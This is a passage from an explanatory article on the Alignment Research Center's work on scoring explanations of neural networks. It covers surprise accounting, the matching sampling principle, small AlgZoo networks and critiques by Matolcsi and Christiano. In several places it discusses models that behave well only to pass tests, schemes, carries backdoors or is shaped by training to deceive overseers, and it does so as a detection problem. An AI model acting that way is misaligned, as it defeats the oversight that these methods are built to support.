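The second was to estimate the permanent of a matrix, which is a sum of products like the determinant but without the minus signs. Three simple estimates use the row sums, the column sums and the sum of all the entries. The weighted combination that meets the requirement can be negative even when no entry is negative. For example, a 3 × 3 matrix with a single 1 and eight 0s has a permanent of 0, but the combined estimate is slightly negative. A more natural combination multiplies the row and column estimates and divides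 by the whole-matrix estimate. It is never negative for a matrix with no negative entries, but it fails the requirement.

Christiano and colleagues rejected the approach. They thought its greatest limitation was perhaps the "seemingly arbitrary" choice of distribution, and they want a method that doesn't require one. So the paper doesn't define the reference class any further than Hilton's reply did.

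### Three readings of the surprise of an explanation

Even if the reference class were fixed, it would still be unclear what to count. People trying to apply the score to neural networks have distinguished three meanings of "surprise of the explanation": description length, information gain and amount of computation. These differ, for example, when applied to covariance propagation, one of ARC's early methods.

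The method estimates the average output of a circuit that adds and multiplies random numbers. It passes averages from wire to wire, applying the presumption of independence except to the pairs that the explanation lists. For those it includes the covariance, a measure of how two quantities vary together:

E[ab] = E[a]·E[b] + Cov(a, b)

For a small example, take three independent inputs z₁, z₂ and z₃, each normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Let a = z₁ + z₂ and b = z₁ + z₃, and let the output be ab. Without an explanation, the estimate is 0 × 0 = 0. The true average is 1, because a and b share z₁. An explanation that lists the pair (a, b) corrects the estimate to 1. Its surprise under each reading is:

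- **Description length:** S(π) = |π|, the number of covariances listed, which is 1 here.
- **Information gain:** S(π) = E[log₂(p(x)/q(x))], where q is the distribution of the wires' values before the explanation and p the distribution after it. The correlation between a and b is 0.5, so for these two wires the gain is −½ log₂(1 − 0.5²) ≈ 0.21 bits.
- **Computational cost:** the number of operations the estimator performs when it uses the explanation.

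The first two readings, description length and information gain, agree on Hilton's circuit. Noticing the OR raises the probability of the actual gate from 1/2 to 1, a gain of 1 bit. Noticing that a pair contains one AND and one OR raises the probability of the actual combination from 1/4 to 1/2, also a gain of 1 bit. The readings disagree in the covariance example, and both are incomplete. Description length again omits the bits needed to identify which pair of wires is involved. A circuit with 1,000 wires has 499,500 pairs, so identifying one takes about 19 bits. Information gain is an average per input, so ten inputs would give 2.1 bits, but the formula doesn't specify how many inputs to count.

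Under both readings, an explanation can also get a low total by moving information into the estimator, which the score doesn't count. Suppose the estimator offers a single choice between using the default estimate and running the circuit on its inputs to report what happens. The explanation "run it" takes 1 bit to specify and leaves no surprise in the behavior, so the total is 1 bit. Milder versions of this problem are hard to avoid. In Hilton's third explanation, the 15 bits cover the pattern of NOT gates, but not the estimator's calculation of how the resulting correlations weaken from layer to layer.

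Counting operations penalizes the trick, because running the circuit on every input takes many of them. Christiano and colleagues also lean toward this reading, describing surprise accounting as a penalty for each computation in an argument. They hoped it would steer a search away from arguments that compute a quantity exhaustively, in whole or in part. An argument that adds up all the positive terms in a sum and ignores the negative ones could still fool the estimator, but it would score badly. However, operations aren't bits, so a score that adds them to the surprise of the behavior needs an exchange rate. Compact proofs had the same problem, and surprise accounting was meant to solve it.

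There is a more general reason why computation has to come in. Let E be the facts that an explanation states and B the behavior. If we compute every probability exactly within one reference class, then

−log₂ P(E) − log₂ P(B|E) = −log₂ P(E and B) ≥ −log₂ P(B)

The left side is the total surprise, and the right side is the surprise of the behavior with no explanation. So with exact probabilities, no explanation can lower the total. Hilton's total can fall to 23 bits only because it starts from 256 bits instead of the exact 4.3 bits calculated earlier. An explanation can improve the score only when the estimator has too little computation to find the exact probability, and ARC's formula doesn't limit that computation.

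### Description length elsewhere in interpretability

Other researchers have used description length as a score by choosing something more definite to describe. In *Interpretability as Compression* (2024), Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey applied minimum description length (MDL) to sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a network's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Rewarding sparsity alone favors ever larger dictionaries with ever more specialized features, and counting the bits needed to communicate the activity corrects for this. On images of handwritten digits, features for substantial line segments gave the shortest descriptions, while features for whole memorized digits or tiny fragments gave longer ones.

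Work on parameter decomposition describes a network's weights rather than its activity. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) split the weights into simple components that add up to the original, only a few of which are needed for any one input. They recovered the known mechanisms of several toy networks. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) reduced the computation the method needs and extended it to slightly larger models. These scores measure how briefly one can describe a network's activity or mechanisms, but not how surprising a particular behavior remains, which is the second term in ARC's sum.

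### Structure as compression

ARC has since moved closer to describing the network itself. In the June 2026 overview of its research, an ARC researcher's current best guess was that certain kinds of compression are the best way to communicate structure. The researcher was not speaking for the whole organization.

A surprising property makes an object easier to compress. For example, the property of reversible circuits in ARC's no-coincidence conjecture carries about 1,477 bits of surprise when n = 10. Identifying a circuit by its position in a list of the circuits with that property therefore takes about 1,477 fewer bits than identifying it by its position in a list of all circuits, not counting a short program to generate the list. But that program would have to test every circuit, so the short description is useless in practice.

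Kolmogorov complexity also fails to separate structure from noise. A random string has nearly the highest possible complexity, even though it has no structure to describe. Sophistication is meant to fix this. It is roughly the length of the shortest program that specifies a set in which the string looks like a typical member. A random string has low sophistication because it is typical of the set of all strings of its length, which a short program can specify. ARC is interested in resource-bounded versions, which count only programs that finish within a time limit.

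The overview's example is AlphaZero, a DeepMind system that learned board games by playing against itself, without a training set. The rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed are in principle enough to reproduce all its weights, so a short program describes the network completely. But running that program means repeating the whole training. Longer programs might produce the weights faster, and the researcher suggests that a sequence of them, each longer and faster than the last, might be the explanation an estimator needs.

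Using sophistication would mean that the reference class is no longer an assumption made beforehand. A very unusual set of weights becomes a typical draw from some other distribution, which the explanation has to specify, and the bits needed to describe that distribution count toward the total. The number of bits would still depend on the programming language. The sequence of programs also brings back the question of how to weigh different quantities against each other, in this case a program's length and its running time.

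## Applying the score to trained networks

In a 2024 post for the Alignment Research Center, Hilton proposes fitting a generic explanation by gradient descent while the network trains. This requires a score that a computer can calculate for a real network. He compares the explanation's free parameters to the "same" and "different" labels on the paired gates of the Boolean circuit. For a real network, the parameters might belong to a variational autoencoder, a model that learns to compress the network's internal activity and generate similar activity. Adjusting them during training lets the explanation account for whatever training put into the weights, including a backdoor (a hidden behavior that a particular input triggers).

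The second term of the score, the surprise that remains given the explanation, lacks two rules that this plan would need. One is a rule for continuous outputs, because any exact value of a continuous quantity has probability zero. Rounding the outputs avoids this problem, but each further decimal place then adds about 3.3 bits per output. The ranking of explanations may stay the same, but the total changes, and Hilton's rule for when to stop looking depends on the total.

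Surprise accounting also lacks a rule for estimates that are single numbers. Suppose an estimator puts a network's accuracy at 98% and the true figure is 98.5%. If the estimator's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points, the true figure (rounded to a tenth of a point) carries about 4.4 bits of surprise. If the standard deviation is 0.1 points, it carries about 18.2 bits. The estimator G(Y|π) returns no standard deviation, so its error alone does not determine the number of bits.

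### Three small networks

ARC has nevertheless used the score on trained networks, with people doing the counting. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* (January 2026) is a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, each trained on a simple algorithmic task. ARC has spent the most time on recurrent networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. A recurrent network reads its input one number at a time and updates a small set of hidden neurons at each step. Here the update is

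h_{t+1} = ReLU(W^hh h_t + W^hi x_t)

where h_t is the hidden state and x_t is the next number. ReLU replaces negative values with zero. A third matrix turns the final hidden state into one score per position, and the highest score is the network's answer.

ARC judges explanations of these networks in two ways. It uses surprise accounting to determine whether it has reached a "full understanding", which it defines as an estimate whose total surprise is as low as the number of bits of optimization used to select the network. For practical purposes, it compares the estimate's mean squared error with that of random sampling for a given amount of computation.

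| Parameters | Numbers in the sequence | Accuracy | Compared with sampling | Full understanding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | About 99.99% | Much more efficient | Yes, at about 40 bits |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | Roughly equal | More or less |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | No adequate estimate | No |

With two inputs, the second-largest number is the smaller one. The 10-parameter network's answer depends on the sign of the difference between two scores. This difference has the form a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, with positive coefficients that change from one wedge of the plane to another. In four of the six wedges, knowing which coefficient is larger is enough to show that the sign is always right. The other two contain the line x₀ = x₁, where the network's answer has to switch. In those two, the coefficients agree to about 1 part in 2¹¹, so the answer switches slightly off the line. The inputs the network gets wrong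 fill about 1/(2π × 2¹¹) of the plane, or 1 in 13,000, which is close to the measured error rate.

ARC counted the surprise as follows:

| What the explanation checks | Bits |
|---|---|
| The signs of all 10 parameters | 10 |
| Whether each of the 4 weights in W^hh is larger than 1 in size | 4 |
| Which coefficient is larger, in 4 wedges | 4 |
| That the coefficients agree to 1 part in 2¹¹, in 2 wedges | 22 |
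| **Total** | **40** |

The calculation is almost exact despite the two missing rules, so hardly any surprise remains in the behavior. As with Hilton's circuit, the count is imprecise. Swapping the two hidden neurons gives an equivalent network with different signs, so two sign patterns would have worked equally well, and the condition should count for one bit less. The number of bits of optimization that training applied, with which the count is compared, is an even rougher estimate. ARC did not calculate it, but judged 40 plausible because training probably had to make the coefficients in the last two wedges nearly equal.

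This explanation goes through the wedges one by one. The number of such regions grows exponentially with the number of steps, so for longer sequences this approach would soon involve more bits of surprise than the weights contain. For the 32-parameter network, ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of cases and produced two estimates that require different amounts of computation. ARC is less sure that it fully understands this network.

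The 432-parameter network has too many regions for that approach, so ARC looked for meaningful quantities in the hidden neurons. One neuron approximately tracks the largest number so far, excluding the latest, and others exclude a different position. These quantities help because excluding a number changes the maximum only if that number was the largest, and the new maximum is then the second-largest. ARC used this principle to build a network by hand with 22 hidden neurons, which reaches 99% accuracy. But the trained network has only 16 hidden neurons, and 11 of them remain largely unexplained, most with dense connections. ARC also can't account for how the errors in its approximations add up. It therefore can't derive the trained network's 95.3% accuracy from the weights. It would regard an estimate that matched sampling as a major breakthrough, and a full understanding would be even harder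 to reach.

Several readers attempted the challenge. One fitted the activity of four neurons with a simple formula based on the two largest numbers so far and the time since the largest appeared. Another found that the hidden state moves along a spiral whose angle encodes position. ARC asked this reader to use this explanation to estimate accuracy by deducing the correlations from the weights instead of observing them.

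A commenter on Paul Christiano's *Returning to ARC* (2026) claims to have done so, reporting an accuracy of 0.953019 both from the weights and from sampling. This match is a reason for doubt, because two independent figures would agree to six decimal places only if the sample contained tens of billions of inputs. Both probably come from the same sample. The code is private, and ARC has not confirmed the result. Christiano, ARC's executive director, wrote in the same discussion that ARC can't yet explain even the simplest networks and that explaining the *AlgZoo* models would be a huge milestone. He was talking about methods that could scale to the largest models, whereas people worked out the explanations of the two smallest networks by hand.

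### Matching random sampling

ARC now concentrates on the second of its two measures. In the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025), this takes the form of a conjecture, the matching sampling principle. Let M_θ be a network with parameters θ. The goal is to estimate its average output over random inputs x. According to a first version of the principle, each architecture has an estimator G, and each setting of θ has an explanation π, such that for every tolerance ε:

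- the length of π is at most of order |θ|, the size of the network;
- G runs in a time of order 1/ε² forward passes (a forward pass is one run of the network on one input);
- the squared error of G is at most ε² times the variance of the network's output;
- G is mechanistic.

The time and error limits come from sampling. The average of 1/ε² random outputs has an expected squared error of ε² times the variance. For the 432-parameter network and ε = 0.01, sampling takes 10,000 forward passes and has a typical error of about 0.2 percentage points.

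Sampling therefore meets the first three conditions, on average, with an empty explanation. The conjecture adds only the requirement that the estimator be "mechanistic", a term for which ARC has no formal definition. Suppose, for example, that a simple heuristic argument gives an average output of 0, and G then runs the network on 100 of its 2ⁿ possible inputs and gets 1 every time. A sampler would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic estimator would return 100/2ⁿ, because it has no structural reason to extrapolate from those 100 inputs to the rest. It would need an explanation of why the other inputs also give 1 before it could return 1.

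ARC uses an example to explain why a method with this handicap should keep up with sampling. A simple argument suggests that a circuit with 100 input bits has an average output of 0.5, but the true average is 0.49. About 10,000 samples would reveal the difference. If it arises because several gates share inputs, π can include the resulting correlations. If instead only the first 10 input bits matter, and the circuit happens to output 1 on 49% of their 1,024 combinations, there is no reason for the 49%. π then contains only the fact that the other 90 bits don't matter, and G runs all 1,024 combinations. With time for only 512, G would do slightly better than sampling, so ARC aims to match sampling in general and expects to beat it on networks with a lot of structure.

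This first version has a flaw. π could simply state the average output, and G could repeat it. The same problem arose with Hilton's circuit, where the statement "this is one of the circuits that always output TRUE" got a better score than any real explanation. ARC's repair is to give the network a second input c, the context, and to ask for the average output in a randomly chosen context:

E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_c[Var_x[M_θ(c, x)]]

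The explanation has to be fixed before the context c is drawn. If contexts are 100 bits long, there are 2¹⁰⁰ of them, far too many for an explanation roughly as large as the network to list an answer for each. ARC requires accuracy only on average over contexts, because a context could encode an arbitrary program, and no explanation fixed in advance could be accurate on the worst one.

Another version is about finding the explanation. For every training algorithm, there should be an explaining algorithm that tracks training, takes a comparable amount of time, and produces a suitable π. If it takes exactly as long as training, explaining the network doubles the total computing time, which ARC considers well worth it to avoid a catastrophe.

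### Results so far

In 2025, ARC solved a few cases in which everything is random and π can be empty. One was estimating the chance that a random direction lies within 90 degrees of every direction on a given random list. The method approximates this condition with a polynomial and updates the polynomial one direction at a time. ARC extended the method to random logic formulas and to the permanents of random matrices with entries of 1 or −1.

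The main result concerns multilayer perceptrons, in which every neuron receives input from every neuron in the previous layer. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) start from the known distribution of the inputs and calculate an approximate distribution for each layer in turn, without running the network on any input. They describe each distribution by its cumulants. The first two orders are the averages and covariances, and higher orders measure departures from a normal distribution. Tracking more orders reduces the error but takes more computation.

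For networks of width n and fixed depth, sampling takes time of order n²/ε² to reach a squared error of order ε². The best new algorithm takes time of order n/ε², so its advantage grows in proportion to the width. The proof assumes polynomial activation functions and a squared error of order 1/n² or smaller. In experiments on ReLU networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the algorithms beat sampling at amounts of computation spanning seven orders of magnitude, in some cases with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. But they often take longer to run, because the team made no serious attempt to optimize the code for the hardware.

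The advantage is larger for rare events. Sampling N inputs reveals almost nothing about an event whose probability is far below 1/N. According to the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026), the new method sometimes estimates probabilities 100 times lower than 1/N to within 30%, using about as much arithmetic as sampling N inputs.

This method does not carry over directly to trained networks. It works because the distributions inside a wide random network are close to normal, so the low orders capture most of what matters. Training can make particular high-order relations important, and there are far too many of these to track them all. ARC hopes to use π to identify which ones to track, updating π slightly after each training step. It has made the most progress on a network with one very wide hidden layer, where training adjusts only the weights after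 that layer. As of 2025, it had worked out what π should contain for such a network but not how to compute the estimate from it efficiently. Hilton said in his October 2025 talk *Low probability estimation* that on small transformers, methods that use the weights beat naive sampling but lost to the best methods that only run the network. ARC has since opened the problem of random networks to outsiders through a contest with AIcrowd, a platform for research competitions.

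Compact proofs had no rule for how much extra computation a tighter bound justifies, and surprise accounting had no rule for combining operations with bits. The new measure solves this problem by using the trade-off that sampling provides, where a hundred times more computation should make the typical error ten times smaller. It also avoids having to convert errors into bits.

Like surprise accounting, the principle limits the size of an explanation, but more loosely. The limit "of order |θ|" restricts how explanations grow as networks grow, but it doesn't determine whether an explanation of one particular network is too long. The principle also drops surprise accounting's single total, so two explanations that both match sampling within the size limit count as equally good, even if one is half as long. Without a total to compare with the amount of optimization, the measure can't show that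 an explanation is complete.

### Cherry-picking

A search for low total surprise may favor explanations that omit inconvenient parts of the network. In an image recognition example from Hilton's 2024 post, a neuron that detects curves passes its signal to a later curve detector. Researchers explain the later neuron by this connection, although an "anti-curve" neuron could be canceling the signal. A heuristic explanation may assume that no such neuron exists until someone points one out.

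Whether the score penalizes the omission depends on the data. Suppose a full explanation of a network includes a harmful component and predicts 97% accuracy, while a partial one leaves it out and predicts 99%. If the network gets 970 of 1,000 test inputs right, the results carry about 194 bits of surprise under the full explanation and 213 under the partial one. The full explanation has the lower total as long as describing the harmful component adds fewer than 19 bits. But if the component acts only in unusual situations and the network gets all 1,000 inputs right, the results carry about 44 bits under the full explanation and 14.5 under the partial one. The partial explanation then has the lower total, so a search that minimizes surprise would leave out a component that matters for safety.

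Under the matching sampling principle, an estimate that is too high counts as an error just like one that is too low, so a method gets no credit for predicting good behavior. ARC also tests a method on many networks, because one estimate could be right by luck. For *AlgZoo*, it suggests adding noise to the weights and averaging the squared error over the resulting networks. ARC doesn't require G to verify π, since a guarantee that holds on average over training runs already covers the accuracy of the explanations.

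These are still averages over a distribution of inputs, so a component that acts in one context in a billion hardly affects them. ARC's plan for safe training addresses this by changing the distribution. A second optimization searches for kinds of input on which a catastrophe is likely, and the estimator is applied to those. Catching rare failures then depends partly on how well this search finds dangerous inputs.

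### Facts that have no explanation inside the network

The other two objections come from David Matolcsi, who worked at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) from October 2023 to January 2025 and left because he doubted that its program could succeed. ARC lists his 2025 posts on its site. His greatest concern was empirical regularities. The language model GPT-2 continues "Barack" with "Obama" because of events in the world, and nothing in its weights explains those events. An explanation therefore has to include some facts of this kind as assumptions. But if "Obama follows Barack" can be an assumption, it is unclear why "the model behaves well whenever we ask it to" cannot. An explanation that included the second assumption would be useless for detecting a model that behaves well only to pass tests.

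An ARC researcher first replied that a formal framework for explaining networks would be valuable even if this question went unanswered. After further discussion, the researcher agreed that the question is unavoidable in any realistic application to alignment, because any model worth worrying about has learned from real data.

In 2026, Christiano replied that ARC now thinks everything in a purely computational system needs an explanation. ARC had previously been willing to accept some logical facts without one, such as the value of a queen in chess. Now, an estimator given the rules of chess and the weights of two chess programs should be able to predict how much losing a queen lowers the chance of winning, and do so more efficiently than by playing games. Only facts about data from an unknown source may be taken as given, and these should be as simple as possible. A fact like "Obama follows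 Barack" takes up a tiny share of a model's parameters, whereas "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself, because stating it requires specifying the model.

*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* adds a reason for treating the model and the data differently. Training has optimized the model's parameters to look good to us and possibly to deceive us, while ARC sees no such pressure on the process that generates the data. It is therefore acceptable to learn about the data from samples. For example, if the inputs follow a normal distribution with an unknown average, one can estimate the average from samples and then calculate the network's expected output mechanistically.

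This works better for Matolcsi's example than for the general problem. "Simple" again means short in some language, and surprise accounting does not specify which language to use. A model's tendency to behave well in tests might also depend on many small facts about its training data, each of them simple. Christiano expects that ARC could test the approach quickly, but only once ARC can explain networks in purely computational settings.

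### Deciding what to explain

Matolcsi's other objection is about how the score would allocate an explanation's limited size and the limited resources for finding it. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has no theory connecting the two. A score that rewards compact explanations would reward deriving both from gravity. The search could then use up its resources rediscovering Newton's physics, which the model never used, before reaching anything related to deception. Matolcsi concluded that the score would have to favor whatever the model itself understands, and he doubted that this idea makes sense for a small network that finds the second-largest number.

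One reader pointed out that ordinary training faces the same problem and solves it. No one specifies which facts a language model should memorize and which it should derive from something more general; training determines this by reducing the loss. Matolcsi found the comparison unconvincing because ordinary training has to capture only what improves predictions, while an explanation also has to capture scheming, which may neither improve the model's performance nor make the explanation simpler.

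Christiano replied in 2026 that explaining the model no longer seems to require any such allocation. ARC now imagines a family of estimators G_m(X|π), where X is the quantity to estimate, π is the explanation, and m is the computing budget. A network with a trillion parameters would have one explanation of about the same size, learned during training, that describes all its learned structure and works for any typical question. π leaves out the endless unstructured details, and the estimator works through more of them as m grows. In the example of the 1,024 combinations, π identifies the ten bits that matter, and the estimator uses its computing budget for the rest.

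For a very specific question, Christiano allows up to n further bits of advice, where n is the number of bits needed to specify the question. The advice is needed because, with enough questions to choose from, a few will have unusual answers by chance, and the explanation of the network's structure wouldn't predict those. In *Explaining computational phenomena*, a talk given in August, Christiano (2026) presented a formalization of the conjecture that every surprising computational phenomenon has a good explanation.

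The allocation problem remains for facts about the data. Christiano proposes learning whatever facts are needed to predict the model's loss, because these should include everything the model could have learned by reducing that loss. This proposal doesn't fully answer Matolcsi's point about scheming. It relies on scheming being part of the model's computation, which the main explanation must cover in full, and ARC has yet to produce such an explanation for a network of 432 parameters. Matolcsi said he was no longer close enough to the work to judge Christiano's update. He had earlier put the chance that the full program succeeds at roughly zero. Christiano puts the chance of reaching ARC's most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete at about 10%. He thinks that if the approach is going to fail, there is a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.
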